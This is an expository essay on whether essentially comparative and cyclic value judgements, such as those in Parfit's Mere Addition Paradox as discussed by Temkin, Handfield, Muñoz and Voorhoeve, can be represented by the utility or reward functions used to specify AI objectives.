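# Essentially Comparative Values and the Representation of AI Objectives as Utility Functions

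## Comparative values and what a utility function demands of them

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe what a rational agent wants. Engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems use similar functions, called reward functions, to set what a system learns to do. An essentially comparative value is one whose bearing on an outcome depends on which alternative the outcome is compared with. People who hold such values may judge outcome A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. No assignment of numbers can agree with all three judgements. This raises the questions of whether an AI system could still be given such values as a utility or reward function, what would be lost in the translation, and whether anyone has a good reason to accept that loss.

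### Betterness, preference and menus

Betterness is the relation "better than, all things considered" between outcomes. Preference is an agent's disposition to rank or choose one option over another. Preference can differ from betterness, since a person may prefer the worse outcome out of habit or error. Evidence about people consists of their judgements and choices, and inferring what is in fact better from that evidence requires a further argument. A menu is the set of options available in a given choice.

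A ranking is complete if, for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. If each is at least as good as the other, they tie. Completeness is easy to doubt. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* questions whether an agent should be able to rank two more people in the world learning to read against two more people living to the age of sixty. Some economists equate preference with choice, which makes preferences automatically complete, because the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists treat preference as a judgement that explains choice, so an agent may be unable to rank some pairs.

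A ranking is transitive if, whenever X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z, and likewise for "at least as good as". People constantly rely on this without noticing. The philosopher Larry Temkin's article *Rethinking the Good* (2014), which condenses his 2012 book of the same title, describes a buyer who has narrowed the choice to seven cars. The buyer test-drives two, drops the worse one, compares the one they kept with the next, and finishes after six comparisons. Dropping a car is safe only if no third car could be worse than the one dropped yet better than the one kept. There is such a car when the judgements form a cycle, a chain that returns to its start. If X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X, then a buyer who drops Y and keeps X has kept a car that is worse than Z, even though Z is worse than Y.

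### What a utility function requires

A utility function u represents a ranking when u(X) is at least as large as u(Y) in exactly those cases where X is at least as good as Y. According to the encyclopedia, some ordinal utility function represents a ranking of a finite set of options if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive.

Any ranking that numbers can reproduce is complete and transitive, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive. Conversely, numbers can reproduce any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options if each option's number is the count of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything in Y's count, so X's number is no lower. If X is strictly better than Y, X's number is higher, because X's count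 also includes X, while Y's does not. Completeness guarantees that every pair falls under one of these cases.

Now suppose that someone judges in a cycle. A utility function that agreed with the judgements would have to satisfy three lines:

1. u(X) > u(Y), because X is better than Y.
2. u(Y) > u(Z), because Y is better than Z.
3. u(Z) > u(X), because Z is better than X.

Lines 1 and 2 give u(X) > u(Z), which contradicts line 3. The argument depends only on the order of the numbers, so a finer scale or a cleverer formula does not remove the contradiction. If Z is only at least as good as X, line 3 becomes u(Z) ≥ u(X), which still contradicts u(X) > u(Z), so a single tie in the loop does not make a utility function possible. A utility function also cannot represent the lack of a ranking between two options, because any two numbers assigned to them are either equal or unequal, which implies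 a tie or a ranking.

An ordinal function represents only the order of outcomes, so it can't be used to weigh risks. Suppose one option gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, for an average of 3, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 may leave the order of all the outcomes unchanged, but it raises the second average to 5 and reverses the comparison. Expected utility theory says an agent should prefer the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility, so it needs a scale on which the differences between numbers are meaningful. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed deriving such a scale from preferences over lotteries. If Amsterdam is someone's worst holiday and Cardiff the best, and the person is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff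 and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale. Once two points on the scale have numbers, preferences over lotteries fix the rest. The theory keeps completeness and transitivity and adds further axioms about lotteries, so cyclic preferences rule out this kind of utility function as well as an ordinal one.

In machine learning, the reward function plays the same role. It assigns a single number, a scalar reward, to each state a system reaches or each output it produces, and training adjusts the system to increase its expected reward. When rewards arrive step by step, their sum, often with later rewards discounted, serves as the utility. The distances between rewards matter as well as their order, because training weighs the chance of one reward against the chance of another. *2534 Lecture 2*, a computer science lecture on utility theory, illustrates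 the appeal of this arrangement over simply specifying behaviour with goals. A system with the goal "coffee" has no guidance when there is no coffee, or when getting it means a thirty-minute wait. A system with the ranking coffee, orange juice, tea can look for the next best option. But a scalar reward puts every pair of outputs in order and never in a cycle, even if the people whose values it is meant to represent don't rank them that way.

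### The Internal Aspects View and the Essentially Comparative View

John Broome holds that the meaning of the word "better" guarantees transitivity, and Temkin reports that Derek Parfit, Thomas Nagel and Tim Scanlon once did too. Temkin concedes that people may use the word that way, but he thinks another use matters more. In that use, to call X better than Y is to claim that, from an impartial perspective, there is most reason to rank X as more desirable, given every factor relevant to comparing the two. Whether that relation is transitive depends on how the relevant factors behave, so the definition alone cannot settle it.

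Temkin describes two ways they might behave. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. To judge an outcome, one considers its welfare, equality, justice, freedom and whatever else counts, allows for interactions among them, and arrives at a degree of goodness. Temkin pictures this degree as a score, such as 1013 units, or a range from 1003 to 1023 if goodness is imprecise.

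If outcomes have precise scores, three principles of practical reasoning follow. Transitivity holds because "is a higher number than" is transitive. The Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, the principle that the comparison of X with Y does not depend on any third option, holds because each score depends only on its own outcome, so adding Z as an option changes neither X's score nor Y's. Temkin's third principle, Like Comparability for Equivalents, requires that if X and Y are equally good, they compare in the same way with any Z. It holds because equally good outcomes have the same score.

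These derivations depend heavily on picturing value as a score on a line. In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz argues that internal value guarantees transitivity only if values can be ranked like numbers on a line, and that Temkin's core idea does not include this assumption. Muñoz notes that if values are ranges, and one range beats another only when all of it lies higher, "better than" stays transitive but "at least as good as" does not. With precise scores, though, the Internal Aspects View is very nearly the claim that a utility function for goodness exists.

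On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors relevant to an outcome's value, or their weight, can depend on the alternative it is compared with. An outcome may then have, in Temkin's words, "one value when considered by itself, another when compared with another outcome" (quoted in Kraut's review of his book, *Rethinking the Good*). Suppose that X beats Y and Y beats Z, each on the factors relevant to that pair. We cannot infer how X compares with Z, because different factors may be relevant to that comparison. This removes the reason to expect transitivity, but does not show that transitivity fails.

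Kraut explains why this need not allow X to be better than Y while Y is better than X. "Is X better than Y?" and "Is Y better than X?" concern the same pair, so the same standards govern both. A third item allows the standards to change. He imagines three baseball teams. The first always beats the second through better pitching, the second always beats the third through better batting, and the third always beats the first through better use of statistics. There is a good case for calling the team that always wins the better of the two, and those judgments form a cycle.

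Temkin's leading example is an ideal he calls the Narrow Person-Affecting View. On this view, one should aim to make the people who will exist whatever one chooses as well off as possible. For people whose existence depends on the choice, one need only avoid harming them, and one harms such a person only if that same person would be better off in another available outcome. Temkin applies the view to ten billion people at a welfare level of 1000 who could settle a second planet. In one plan, they rise to 1100 and ten billion newcomers live at 800. In another, they fall to 800 and the same newcomers live at 1100.

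If the status quo is the only alternative, the plan that favours the existing people is an improvement, because they gain and the newcomers, who would otherwise not exist, suffer no harm. The plan that favours the newcomers is worse than the status quo, because the existing people lose 200 each and adding happy newcomers does not make up for that. But when the choice is between the two plans, the newcomers will exist either way, so their interests count in full and the plans are equally good. Two equally good outcomes therefore compare differently with a third, which violates Like Comparability for Equivalents. The case also threatens the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, because when both plans are available, newcomers at 800 have 300 less than they could have had, and that shortfall counts as harm.

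Temkin admits that the ideal gives implausible results in many cases. One is Parfit's Non-Identity Problem, where the choice determines which people will exist, so the worse choice may be worse for nobody. He claims only that the ideal is plausible and relevant across a large range of comparisons. He also thinks the best versions of several other ideals, including concern for total welfare and for the worst off, are essentially comparative. A reader who denies all of this can keep the Internal Aspects View, but then has to explain away some very common judgements.

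### A worked example

The most important judgements here come from Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which Temkin used to challenge transitivity in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987). The version below uses small populations and a welfare scale on which any life above 0 is worth living. A life at 20 is modest but good to have.

| Outcome | Who exists | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
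| A | 10 people at 100 | 1000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 at 100, and 10 others at 20 | 1200 | 60 |
| B | the same 20 people as in A+, all at 70 | 1400 | 70 |

*A is better than B.* The ten people who exist in both outcomes have a welfare of 100 in A but only 70 in B. B also contains ten other people at 70, but they would have missed nothing in A because they would never have existed. Someone who cares more about making existing people happy than about creating happy people will not think that the added lives justify the loss. Average welfare also falls from 100 to 70. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, disagrees because B's total is higher by 400.

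*B is better than A+.* Both outcomes contain the same twenty people. Moving from A+ to B lowers welfare by 30 each for ten of them and raises it by 50 each for the other ten, a net gain of 200. The average rises and the inequality disappears. The underlying principle, which Rocché lists as Non-Antiegalitarianism in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, is that if two populations are the same size and one has both higher average welfare and more equality, that one is better.

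*A+ is better than A.* The original ten are exactly as well off as before, and ten more people have lives worth living. The inequality in A+ counts against it when we compare it with B, because the worse-off ten could have had 70. It seems to matter much less when we compare A+ with A, since the only way to avoid it would be for the worse-off ten never to live. The Essentially Comparative View allows the same gap between 100 and 20 to carry different weight in different comparisons, while the Internal Aspects View rules this out.

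The judgement that A+ is better than A is stronger than Temkin's starting claim. According to Handfield's *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Temkin first claims that A+ is at least as good as A, then suggests that it would be strictly better in some variations. Rocché's Mere Addition Principle is the even more cautious claim that the larger population is at least not worse. Rendall, in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, writes of a similar case that A+ "seems at least as good as A, if not better". The strict judgement gives a full cycle and is easier to work with, but doubting it does little to avoid the problem, because if A+ is at least as good as A, and A is better than B, transitivity still makes A+ better than B. This contradicts the judgement that B is better than A+. Raising the original ten to 101 in A+ would make the strict judgement firmer,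 because the addition would then benefit them too.

A rule made up for this example produces all three strict judgements. When two outcomes are compared, the gains and losses of people who exist in both count in full, and the welfare of people who exist in only one of them counts at a quarter of its value.

- A against B: the original ten are 300 better off in A, and the extra lives in B count for a quarter of 700, or 175. A wins by 125.
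- B against A+: everyone exists in both outcomes, so all gains and losses count in full. B wins by 200.
- A+ against A: the extra lives count for a quarter of 200. A+ wins by 50.

Any fraction above zero and below 3/7 gives the same cycle. At exactly zero, A+ ties with A, which fits Temkin's basic case. The rule is precise, and someone could apply it without hesitation or error, so a cycle can arise without vagueness or confusion. The rule gives no fixed weight to the welfare of the second ten people, because their lives count in full when the alternative contains them and at a quarter when it does not. The arithmetic does not show whether the rule is a good one.

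Each judgement in the cycle concerns a menu of two outcomes. Handfield makes this explicit by attaching the menu to the relation, so that A is better than B given {A, B}, B is better than A+ given {A+, B}, and A+ is better than A given {A, A+}. As far as Handfield knows, Temkin takes no position on how any pair compares when all three outcomes are available. If the pairwise judgements do carry over to the larger menu, the chooser regards every alternative as worse than some other, so betterness can no longer guide the choice, as Voorhoeve (2013) points out in *Vaulting Intuition*.

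Temkin once concluded that betterness is not transitive, based on cases like this and on spectra of pains that grow milder as they grow longer. He now considers that conclusion too strong. He thinks that the judgements about these cases and transitivity cannot all be true, that each is hard to give up, and that people will disagree for years about which to drop.

An AI developer would encounter such values in data from many people. Suppose a panel compares the three outcomes in pairs, and every member picks a side in each comparison. In this invented example, 80% judge A better than B, 70% judge B better than A+, and 60% judge A+ better than A, so the majority view is a cycle. A group whose members all have consistent rankings can also produce a cyclic majority, a result known as Condorcet's Paradox, so the cycle alone doesn't prove that any member's own judgements are cyclic. But a member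 with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three judgements, so if every member were consistent, the shares could add up to at most 200%. They add up to 210%, so at least 10% of the members must hold all three judgements and so have cyclic judgements themselves.

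## When comparative values leave a ranking and when they do not

The judgements about A, A+ and B form a cycle, but not all essentially comparative values do. Some give a consistent ranking with gaps in it, and others give a ranking that is consistent on each menu but changes from one menu to the next. A cycle can also arise among outcomes whose values never change, so a cycle does not show that values are essentially comparative. Each of these cases poses a different problem for representation by a utility function.

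### Two readings of the view

According to Handfield, Temkin's definition of the Essentially Comparative View has two readings. On the weak reading, an outcome's own features do not fix how good it is. On the strong reading, the features of two outcomes taken together do not fix which is better. The strong claim implies the weak one, because if each outcome's features fixed how good it was, the features of both would fix which was better.

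The weak claim does not imply the strong one. In Handfield's example, Tolstoy's novels may be a greater artistic achievement than Turgenev's, while neither ranks above, below or level with Tchaikovsky's music. The features of each pair alone determine how that pair compares. Yet the three bodies of work cannot all have degrees of artistic achievement, because any two degrees would be comparable.

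To find out what each reading implies about transitivity, Handfield invents two relations between physical objects.

### A relation with gaps

One object is *more fleepish* than another if it is at least two inches taller. Two objects are unranked if their heights differ by less than two inches. Take four objects that are 70, 71, 72 and 74 inches tall. The 74-inch object is more fleepish than the 72-inch one, which is more fleepish than the 70-inch one. The 74-inch object is also more fleepish than the 70-inch one, as transitivity requires. The relation is transitive for any heights, because two gaps of at least two inches add up to at least four. But it is incomplete, since the 71-inch object is unranked against both the 70-inch and the 72-inch objects.

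These gaps are not ties, because if the 71-inch object were exactly as fleepish as each of its neighbours, the neighbours would be equally fleepish, and the taller one is more fleepish. Height is a fairly good utility function here, because whenever one object is more fleepish than another, it is also taller. But height also puts the 71-inch object above the 70-inch one, although the relation doesn't rank those two.

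The same compromise works for any finite, incomplete ranking without cycles. One can give the highest number to an option that no other option beats, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining options, using a lower number each time. These numbers agree with every judgement in the ranking, but they also order pairs of options that it left unranked.

By analogy, betterness could be transitive even if outcomes had no degrees of goodness. Handfield concludes that the weak reading is necessary for intransitivity but not sufficient. He also suspects that anyone who accepts the weak reading and keeps transitivity must accept gaps in the ranking. Without gaps, betterness would rank every pair transitively, some utility function would represent it, and the function's numbers would look very much like the degrees of goodness that the weak reading denies.

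Handfield calls this argument suggestive, but it isn't conclusive. Muñoz discusses a rule that ranks baseball teams by their number of wins against the others in a group. The ranking is complete and transitive, but a team's number of wins depends on which other teams are in the group. Suppose that A beats B but loses to C and D, while B beats both C and D. B finishes above A, with two wins to one, but A would have finished above B if C and D had not taken part. So a complete and transitive ranking can be based on numbers that don't come from the options' own features.

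If the choice is between gaps in the ranking and intransitivity, Handfield prefers gaps. Many philosophers already accept that some values are incommensurable, while intransitive betterness is highly unorthodox. And if value depends in some way on how people respond to things, the limits of their judgement may well leave some outcomes unranked.

In the Mere Addition case, however, leaving only one pair unranked does not restore transitivity. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, transitivity makes A better than A+, so A and A+ cannot be left unranked. Any two judgements in the cycle likewise imply the reverse of the third, so one has to withdraw at least two to avoid reversing any.

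### A cycle from the objects' own features

Handfield's other relation, *more ertnog*, combines height with weight. If two objects differ in height by two inches or more, the taller one is more ertnog. If they differ by less, the heavier one is. The figures below illustrate the rule.

| Object | Height | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| X | 70 in | 180 lb |
| Y | 71 in | 170 lb |
| Z | 72 in | 160 lb |

X and Y differ in height by one inch, so weight determines the ranking and X is more ertnog than Y. Y and Z also differ by one inch, so Y is more ertnog than Z. But X and Z differ by two inches, so height determines the ranking and Z is more ertnog than X.

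Anyone with a tape measure and scales can check each judgement without knowing about any object outside the pair. The features of the two objects therefore fix every comparison, contrary to the strong reading, yet the relation still cycles. So intransitivity does not require the strong reading. Weight is relevant to two of the comparisons but not the third, the same pattern Temkin finds in moral judgements.

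The made-up rule for A, A+ and B is like "more ertnog", provided that the identities of the people in an outcome count among the outcome's own features. The rule counts a life at a quarter of its value when the alternative does not contain it. To apply it to two outcomes, we only need to know who exists in each and how well off they are.

Temkin has resisted that proviso, arguing that the Internal Aspects View is meant to judge outcomes in the abstract, without regard to who is in them. Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, replies that this confuses two contrasts, one between an outcome's features and those of its alternatives, and another between a snapshot of the outcome and its history. Denying that alternatives matter gives no reason to ignore an outcome's history or the identities of the people in it. This seems right, since it is hard to think of a fact more internal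 to an outcome than who lives in it.

### Betterness relative to a menu

Dancy uses the same distinction to separate two explanations of why the inequality in A+ seems harmless next to A. The first is that the inequality came about through the addition of people with good lives. A+, considered with its history, then has the same value in every comparison, so transitivity holds and the paradox remains unsolved. The second is that the inequality is harmless because the alternative is A, and only this explanation makes the value of A+ depend on the alternatives.

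Interactions within an outcome don't prevent a ranking either. Dancy illustrates G. E. Moore's theory of organic wholes with a crime worth −5 and a punishment whose pain is also worth −5. If punishing the crime creates a further good worth 6, the whole is worth −4, whatever one compares it with.

In discussing the strong reading, Handfield shows that betterness can depend on the alternatives and still be transitive, which Dancy assumes is impossible. If the features of two outcomes don't settle which is better, something else must, and Temkin often suggests that it is the set of available options, or menu. Transitivity is then most naturally stated for a fixed menu: if x is better than y given menu q, and y is better than z given q, then x is better than z given q. Betterness can satisfy this condition on every menu even if which of two outcomes is better changes from one menu to another.

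In the running example, each two-outcome menu contains only one comparison, so no ranking of it can violate transitivity. On the full menu {A, A+, B}, the order could be A, then B, then A+, which contains no cycle.

Temkin's challenge must therefore concern a more demanding property, which Handfield calls super-transitivity. It requires that if x is better than y and y is better than z given one menu, then x is better than z given every menu. This property lets people reuse earlier conclusions. Someone who has found apples better than bananas, and bananas better than carrots, expects apples to be better than carrots on another day with other things on offer. If the order on the full menu is A, B, A+ from best to worst, super-transitivity requires A to be better than A+ when they are the only two options. In the running example, A+ is better than A in that case, so super-transitivity fails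 even though no menu contains a cycle.

The order A, A+, B satisfies super-transitivity, because A is also better than B on the smaller menu. But it puts A above A+ and A+ above B, and each of these judgements reverses when only the two options being compared are available. Handfield calls the property that excludes such reversals super-asymmetry. It requires that if x is better than y given one menu, y is not better than x given any other. He notes that this property fails if either A or B is uniquely best on the full menu.

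Every complete and transitive ranking of the full menu reverses at least one of the pairwise judgements, unless all three outcomes tie. If one outcome ranks first alone, it ranks above the outcome that beats it in a pair. If two tie for first, the last outcome ranks below one that it beats in a pair. Counting wins, as in the baseball ranking, produces the three-way tie because each outcome wins one comparison and loses one.

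Handfield thinks that Temkin overrates the inferences that super-transitivity allows. Transitivity within each menu already guarantees that some option is no worse than any other, so betterness can still guide the choice. Transitivity within menus is the more important property, but losing super-transitivity is serious in practice. If betterness depends on the menu, the buyer choosing among seven cars can't safely drop the loser of a test drive, even when each menu has a good ranking. Handfield advises against combining judgements from different menus, which would rule out much of what people do with pairwise comparisons.

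Some of the disagreement comes from the word "nontransitive". According to *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity*, Temkin uses it both for relations that violate transitivity and for cases where transitivity does not apply because no single relation holds between all the alternatives. Judgements that depend on the menu are of the second kind. One could also include the menu in the description of each outcome, so that A chosen over B and A chosen over A+ become different outcomes.

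Handfield notes that if the right menu for comparing x with y is always just {x, y}, the menu contributes nothing. The features of the pair again fix the comparison, and the relation behaves like "more ertnog". So if a person holds to the judgements about A, A+ and B whatever else is available, those judgements form a genuine cycle, but if the person would revise them once all three outcomes were available, they may belong to a betterness relation that is transitive on every menu. The panel imagined earlier compares only pairs, so its answers are consistent with either case.

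### Cycles among fixed values

Muñoz comes at the issue from the other side and asks whether betterness can cycle when nothing about an outcome's value depends on comparison. He breaks the reasoning that leads from internal value to transitivity into three conditions:

- **Scores:** one outcome is better than another if and only if it has the higher value when the two are compared.
- **Internal scoring:** an outcome has the same value whatever the alternative is.
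- **One-dimensional scoring:** each value corresponds to a real number, and a higher value has a greater number.

Internal scoring and one-dimensional scoring together imply transitivity. Suppose that A is better than B and B is better than C. Under internal scoring, B has the same value in both comparisons. Under one-dimensional scoring, the values of A, B and C are then three numbers in descending order, so A is better than C. Without one-dimensional scoring, "higher value" might not be transitive.

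Muñoz adapts Condorcet's Paradox, from voting theory, to show that the failure is possible. Alan, Betty and Chico need to choose one snack for the whole group. The numbers show how good each option is for each person.

| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Betty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chico | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 11 | 7 | 3 |

Alan, Betty and Chico each have a transitive ranking of apples, bananas and cherries. But if the majority decides each pair, the group's preferences form a cycle, because Alan and Chico prefer apples to bananas, Alan and Betty prefer bananas to cherries, and Betty and Chico prefer cherries to apples.

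Muñoz's adaptation replaces the voters with dimensions of value inside a single evaluation. The value of apples for everyone is the list (10, 0, 1), and one list is higher than another if it is higher in most places. The lists stay the same in every comparison, and each place always counts equally. Scores and internal scoring both hold, yet apples are better than bananas, bananas better than cherries, and cherries better than apples. Adding up each list would restore one-dimensional scoring and the transitive order of apples, bananas, cherries.

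Muñoz doesn't recommend majority rule as an account of goodness, because it ignores how much better an option is along each dimension. Even multiplying Alan's numbers by a million would leave cherries ahead of apples. The example proves that fixed values allow cycles, but it gives no reason to think that betterness is actually cyclic. It also shows that intransitivity requires the weak reading, as Handfield claims, only if degrees of goodness lie on a line.

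More plausible rules can also produce cycles. Temkin once had to choose between no fireplace, a fairly comfortable one for $800 and a very comfortable one for $1,100. The $1,100 fireplace may seem worth the extra $300, and the $800 one may seem worth buying over none, yet $1,100 may seem too much to spend on any fireplace. Muñoz sees the structure of "more ertnog" here, because a large difference in cost determines the choice, while comfort can determine it when the difference is small.

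He treats a famous series of populations in the same way. Population 1 has 10^11 people at a welfare of 100. Each later population has ten times as many people and a welfare one point lower, so population 100 has 10^110 people at a welfare of 1. Suppose we compare two populations by average welfare if their averages differ by 99 points or more, and by total welfare otherwise. Every population is then better than the one before it, but the first is better than the last. Three populations are enough to produce this cycle. Population 100 beats population 50 and population 50 beats population 1 on total welfare, but population 1 beats population 100 on average welfare.

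The running example fits this treatment too. Each outcome can be described by a fixed list of twenty welfare levels, one for each possible person, with ten blanks in the list for A. The quarter-weight rule compares two lists and discounts a person's welfare if the other list has a blank for that person. The lists are the same in every comparison, but the rule still ranks A, A+ and B in a cycle.

### Temkin's case for tying cycles to comparison

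Before Muñoz wrote, Persson (2014) argued in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"* that internal features can be a source of nontransitivity. He accepts Temkin's explanation of the Mere Addition case, but finds the appeal to changing factors less convincing for a long series of populations, because the same factors, quantity and quality of welfare, seem relevant throughout.

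Persson's alternative begins with differences too small to affect value. Suppose two painful stimulations differ by one unit in the physical properties that cause pain, and people can't feel a difference that small. The two are equally painful and equally bad. A third stimulation may differ from the second by one more unit and be equally bad as well. But the first and third differ by two units, which may be enough to feel, so one of them may be worse. "Equally bad" would then not be transitive, although the badness of each stimulation depends only on its own properties.

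Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, answers that if values are fixed, Y can't equal both X and Z when X and Z differ in value. Suppose X's features give it the value K, and Z's features give it a different value, M. Y's features can give it the value K or the value M, but not both. If Y seems equal to both X and Z, people may be subject to something like an optical illusion, which disappears when they consider all three together. Or Y may really have one value when compared with X and another when compared with Z, as the Essentially Comparative View allows.

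He also denies that the important cases depend on differences too small to notice. In one of his spectrums, everyone has a very long life. The first outcome contains two years of excruciating pain and 15 mosquito bites a month, the second contains four years of slightly milder pain and the same number of bites, and so on. The last contains 16 bites a month and no torture. Most people think each step makes things worse, because the pain lasts twice as long and is almost as bad. Yet they think the last outcome is better than the first, because one extra bite a month never adds up to two years of torture. People can easily tell the outcomes apart, but they use one principle to compare neighbouring outcomes and another to compare distant ones.

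Temkin describes both principles as limited in scope. A principle is essentially comparative in his sense if it applies when comparing one outcome with a second but not when comparing that outcome with a third. He makes the same point about the Pareto Principle, roughly the idea that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. So he thinks the Essentially Comparative View best explains the cases where transitivity seems doubtful. He allows that another version of the Internal Aspects View might exist, but objects that nobody has given even "the broadest sketch" of one without the numerical model.

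Muñoz's lists now provide such a sketch. The argument about K and M doesn't apply to them, because it shows only that "has the same value as" is transitive when values are fixed. No outcome in Muñoz's cycles has to have two values, because the intransitivity comes from the rule that ranks one list above another.

But Temkin's broader explanation holds up better than his argument against Persson. In the fireplace and population cases, a factor decides some comparisons and doesn't count in others, so the rules are limited in scope. Muñoz grants that these rules are comparative in a broad sense and denies only that the values themselves shift. Majority rule isn't limited in scope, since every dimension counts in every comparison, but Muñoz himself thinks it is a poor account of goodness. Cycles therefore don't logically require comparativity of any kind, though the more plausible examples all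 involve factors whose relevance varies.

The remaining disagreement is partly about how to describe the same judgements. Muñoz shows that nearly any ranking based on fixed lists can be rewritten by giving each option a single number that depends on the alternative, for instance 1 for the better option in each pair and 0 for the worse. Broome holds that two theories of value are equivalent if they agree on every comparison. Muñoz suspects that this agreement is not enough, because an outcome's value should reflect every way it is good, including ways that make no difference to a particular comparison. Both descriptions contain the same cycle, so choosing between them does not make a utility function possible.

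### What each case does to a utility function

For writing a utility function, the pattern of the judgements matters more than its source. A ranking that depends on the menu may also have gaps or cycles on some menus.

| Case | Examples | What a single utility function can do | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete but transitive | "More fleepish" | Agree with every judgement in the ranking | It ranks or ties pairs that are unranked |
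| Cyclic in pairs | "More ertnog"; majority rule for snacks; A, A+ and B if the pairwise judgements hold on every menu | Agree with at most two of the three judgements in a three-way cycle | It reverses at least one judgement or turns it into a tie |
| Menu-relative, and complete and transitive on each menu | Baseball teams ranked by wins; A, A+ and B if the judgements change on the full menu | Represent the ranking on any one menu | It may misrank options on other menus, and a separate function for each menu of two or more options means 4 functions for three options and 1,013 for ten |

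## Writing the alternatives into the outcome

The three judgements about A, A+ and B form a cycle only if the A that beats B is the same outcome as the A that loses to A+. The standard repair denies this. It treats "A when B was available" and "A when A+ was available" as different outcomes, so that utility becomes u(x, S), the value of choosing option x from menu S. The judgements then require:

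1. u(A, {A, B}) > u(B, {A, B})
2. u(B, {A+, B}) > u(A+, {A+, B})
3. u(A+, {A, A+}) > u(A, {A, A+})

With an ordinary utility function, each outcome's number appeared in two lines, and the lines together produced a contradiction. These three lines contain six different terms, each appearing only once, so no line constrains another. All three hold if every term on the left is 1 and every term on the right is 0.

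The quarter-weight rule gives less arbitrary numbers. Suppose we count people's welfare in full if they exist in every option on the menu, and at a quarter if they don't. The results for pairs are the same as before, and the rule also covers the full menu.

| Menu | A | A+ | B | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 1000 | | 875 | A |
| {A+, B} | | 1200 | 1400 | B |
| {A, A+} | 1000 | 1050 | | A+ |
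| {A, A+, B} | 1000 | 1050 | 875 | A+ |

Every row has a consistent order. The last row puts A+ above B, although B beats A+ when they are the only two options. This is no longer a contradiction, because A+ and B each become a different outcome when A is also available.

The table also shows that the repair doesn't always require writing the whole menu into the outcome. A has the same value everywhere, while A+ and B have two values each, depending on whether the second ten people exist regardless of the choice. The five resulting outcomes form a single order: B at 1400, A+ at 1200, A+ at 1050, A at 1000 and B at 875.

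### Which differences may count

The notation doesn't limit how finely one can divide outcomes. B chosen on Tuesday could be a different outcome from B chosen on Wednesday. Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

Voorhoeve uses a version of this test to defend transitivity. He considers a view on which people have claims to be helped, and a claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. One should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength. Suppose the options are to cure one young person of a terminal illness, to save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or to save several billion from a very slight one.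 When only two options are available, the view could favour the 10,000 over the one and the billions over the 10,000, but it favours the one over the billions, because a very slight impairment is irrelevant next to a death. When all three are available, it favours the 10,000.

Voorhoeve removes the apparent cycle by including in each outcome whether the claims it satisfies are relevant. From best to worst, the order is then:

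- saving the billions when their claims are relevant
- saving the 10,000
- saving the one
- saving the billions when their claims are irrelevant

This order is transitive, and it needs only one extra fact about each outcome.

Voorhoeve's test is more permissive than Broome's. He distinguishes outcomes by whatever features count as grounds for choice on a given moral view, because he thinks that rational choice doesn't require people to hold particular values. Broome's wording requires the preference itself to be rational. In the running example, the two versions of B contain the same twenty people, all at 70. Someone who accepts the Narrow Person-Affecting View has a reason to distinguish the two versions, because on that view the newcomers' interests count in full only when they will exist anyway. Someone who thinks that only the lives in an outcome can make it better or worse has no such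 reason and must give up one of the three judgements. Under this test, a dispute about transitivity therefore becomes a dispute about what it is rational to care about.

Handfield objects that the repair begs the question against the Essentially Comparative View. If an outcome's description includes the menu, the features of two outcomes again determine which is better, contrary to the strong reading of the view. Voorhoeve would still call the value comparative, because relevance is not one of the outcome's internal features. This disagreement affects how the view is defined, but not whether a utility function exists.

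### What becomes of pairwise comparison

According to Voorhoeve, Temkin objects that under this repair, people may no longer be able to find the best option through a series of pairwise comparisons. If B next to A+ is a different outcome from B next to A, a result from one comparison may not apply to the next.

Voorhoeve and Handfield both consider this inference less important than having some option that is no worse than any other, which the repaired ranking still guarantees. Voorhoeve also thinks that Temkin exaggerates the loss. Suppose a long series of options starts with saving one life, and each later option saves more people from a slightly smaller harm. If the life can be saved, the claims in the first nine options are relevant and the rest are not. Each option from the second to the ninth is better than the one before it, and the first is better than everything from the tenth onward.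 We can therefore still use a series of pairwise comparisons to find the best option, which is the ninth.

But this works only because someone has already looked at all the options, noticed that a life is at stake and marked every claim as relevant or irrelevant. Temkin's car buyer test-drives cars as they come. If a chooser did the same and the option of saving a life turned up last, they would have to mark the earlier options again and repeat the comparisons. Pairwise comparison can still be used to calculate the answer, but the chooser now has to know all the options in advance.

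### The charge of emptiness

A more serious worry is that u(x, S) can fit any pattern of choices. With three options there are three menus of two and one menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to pick one option from each menu. An ordinary utility function without ties allows only 6 of these patterns, one for each ranking. A function of the option and the menu allows all 24, because in each menu we can give 1 to whatever the person picked and 0 to everything else. So we can't predict anything about someone's choices just from knowing that they maximize some such function.

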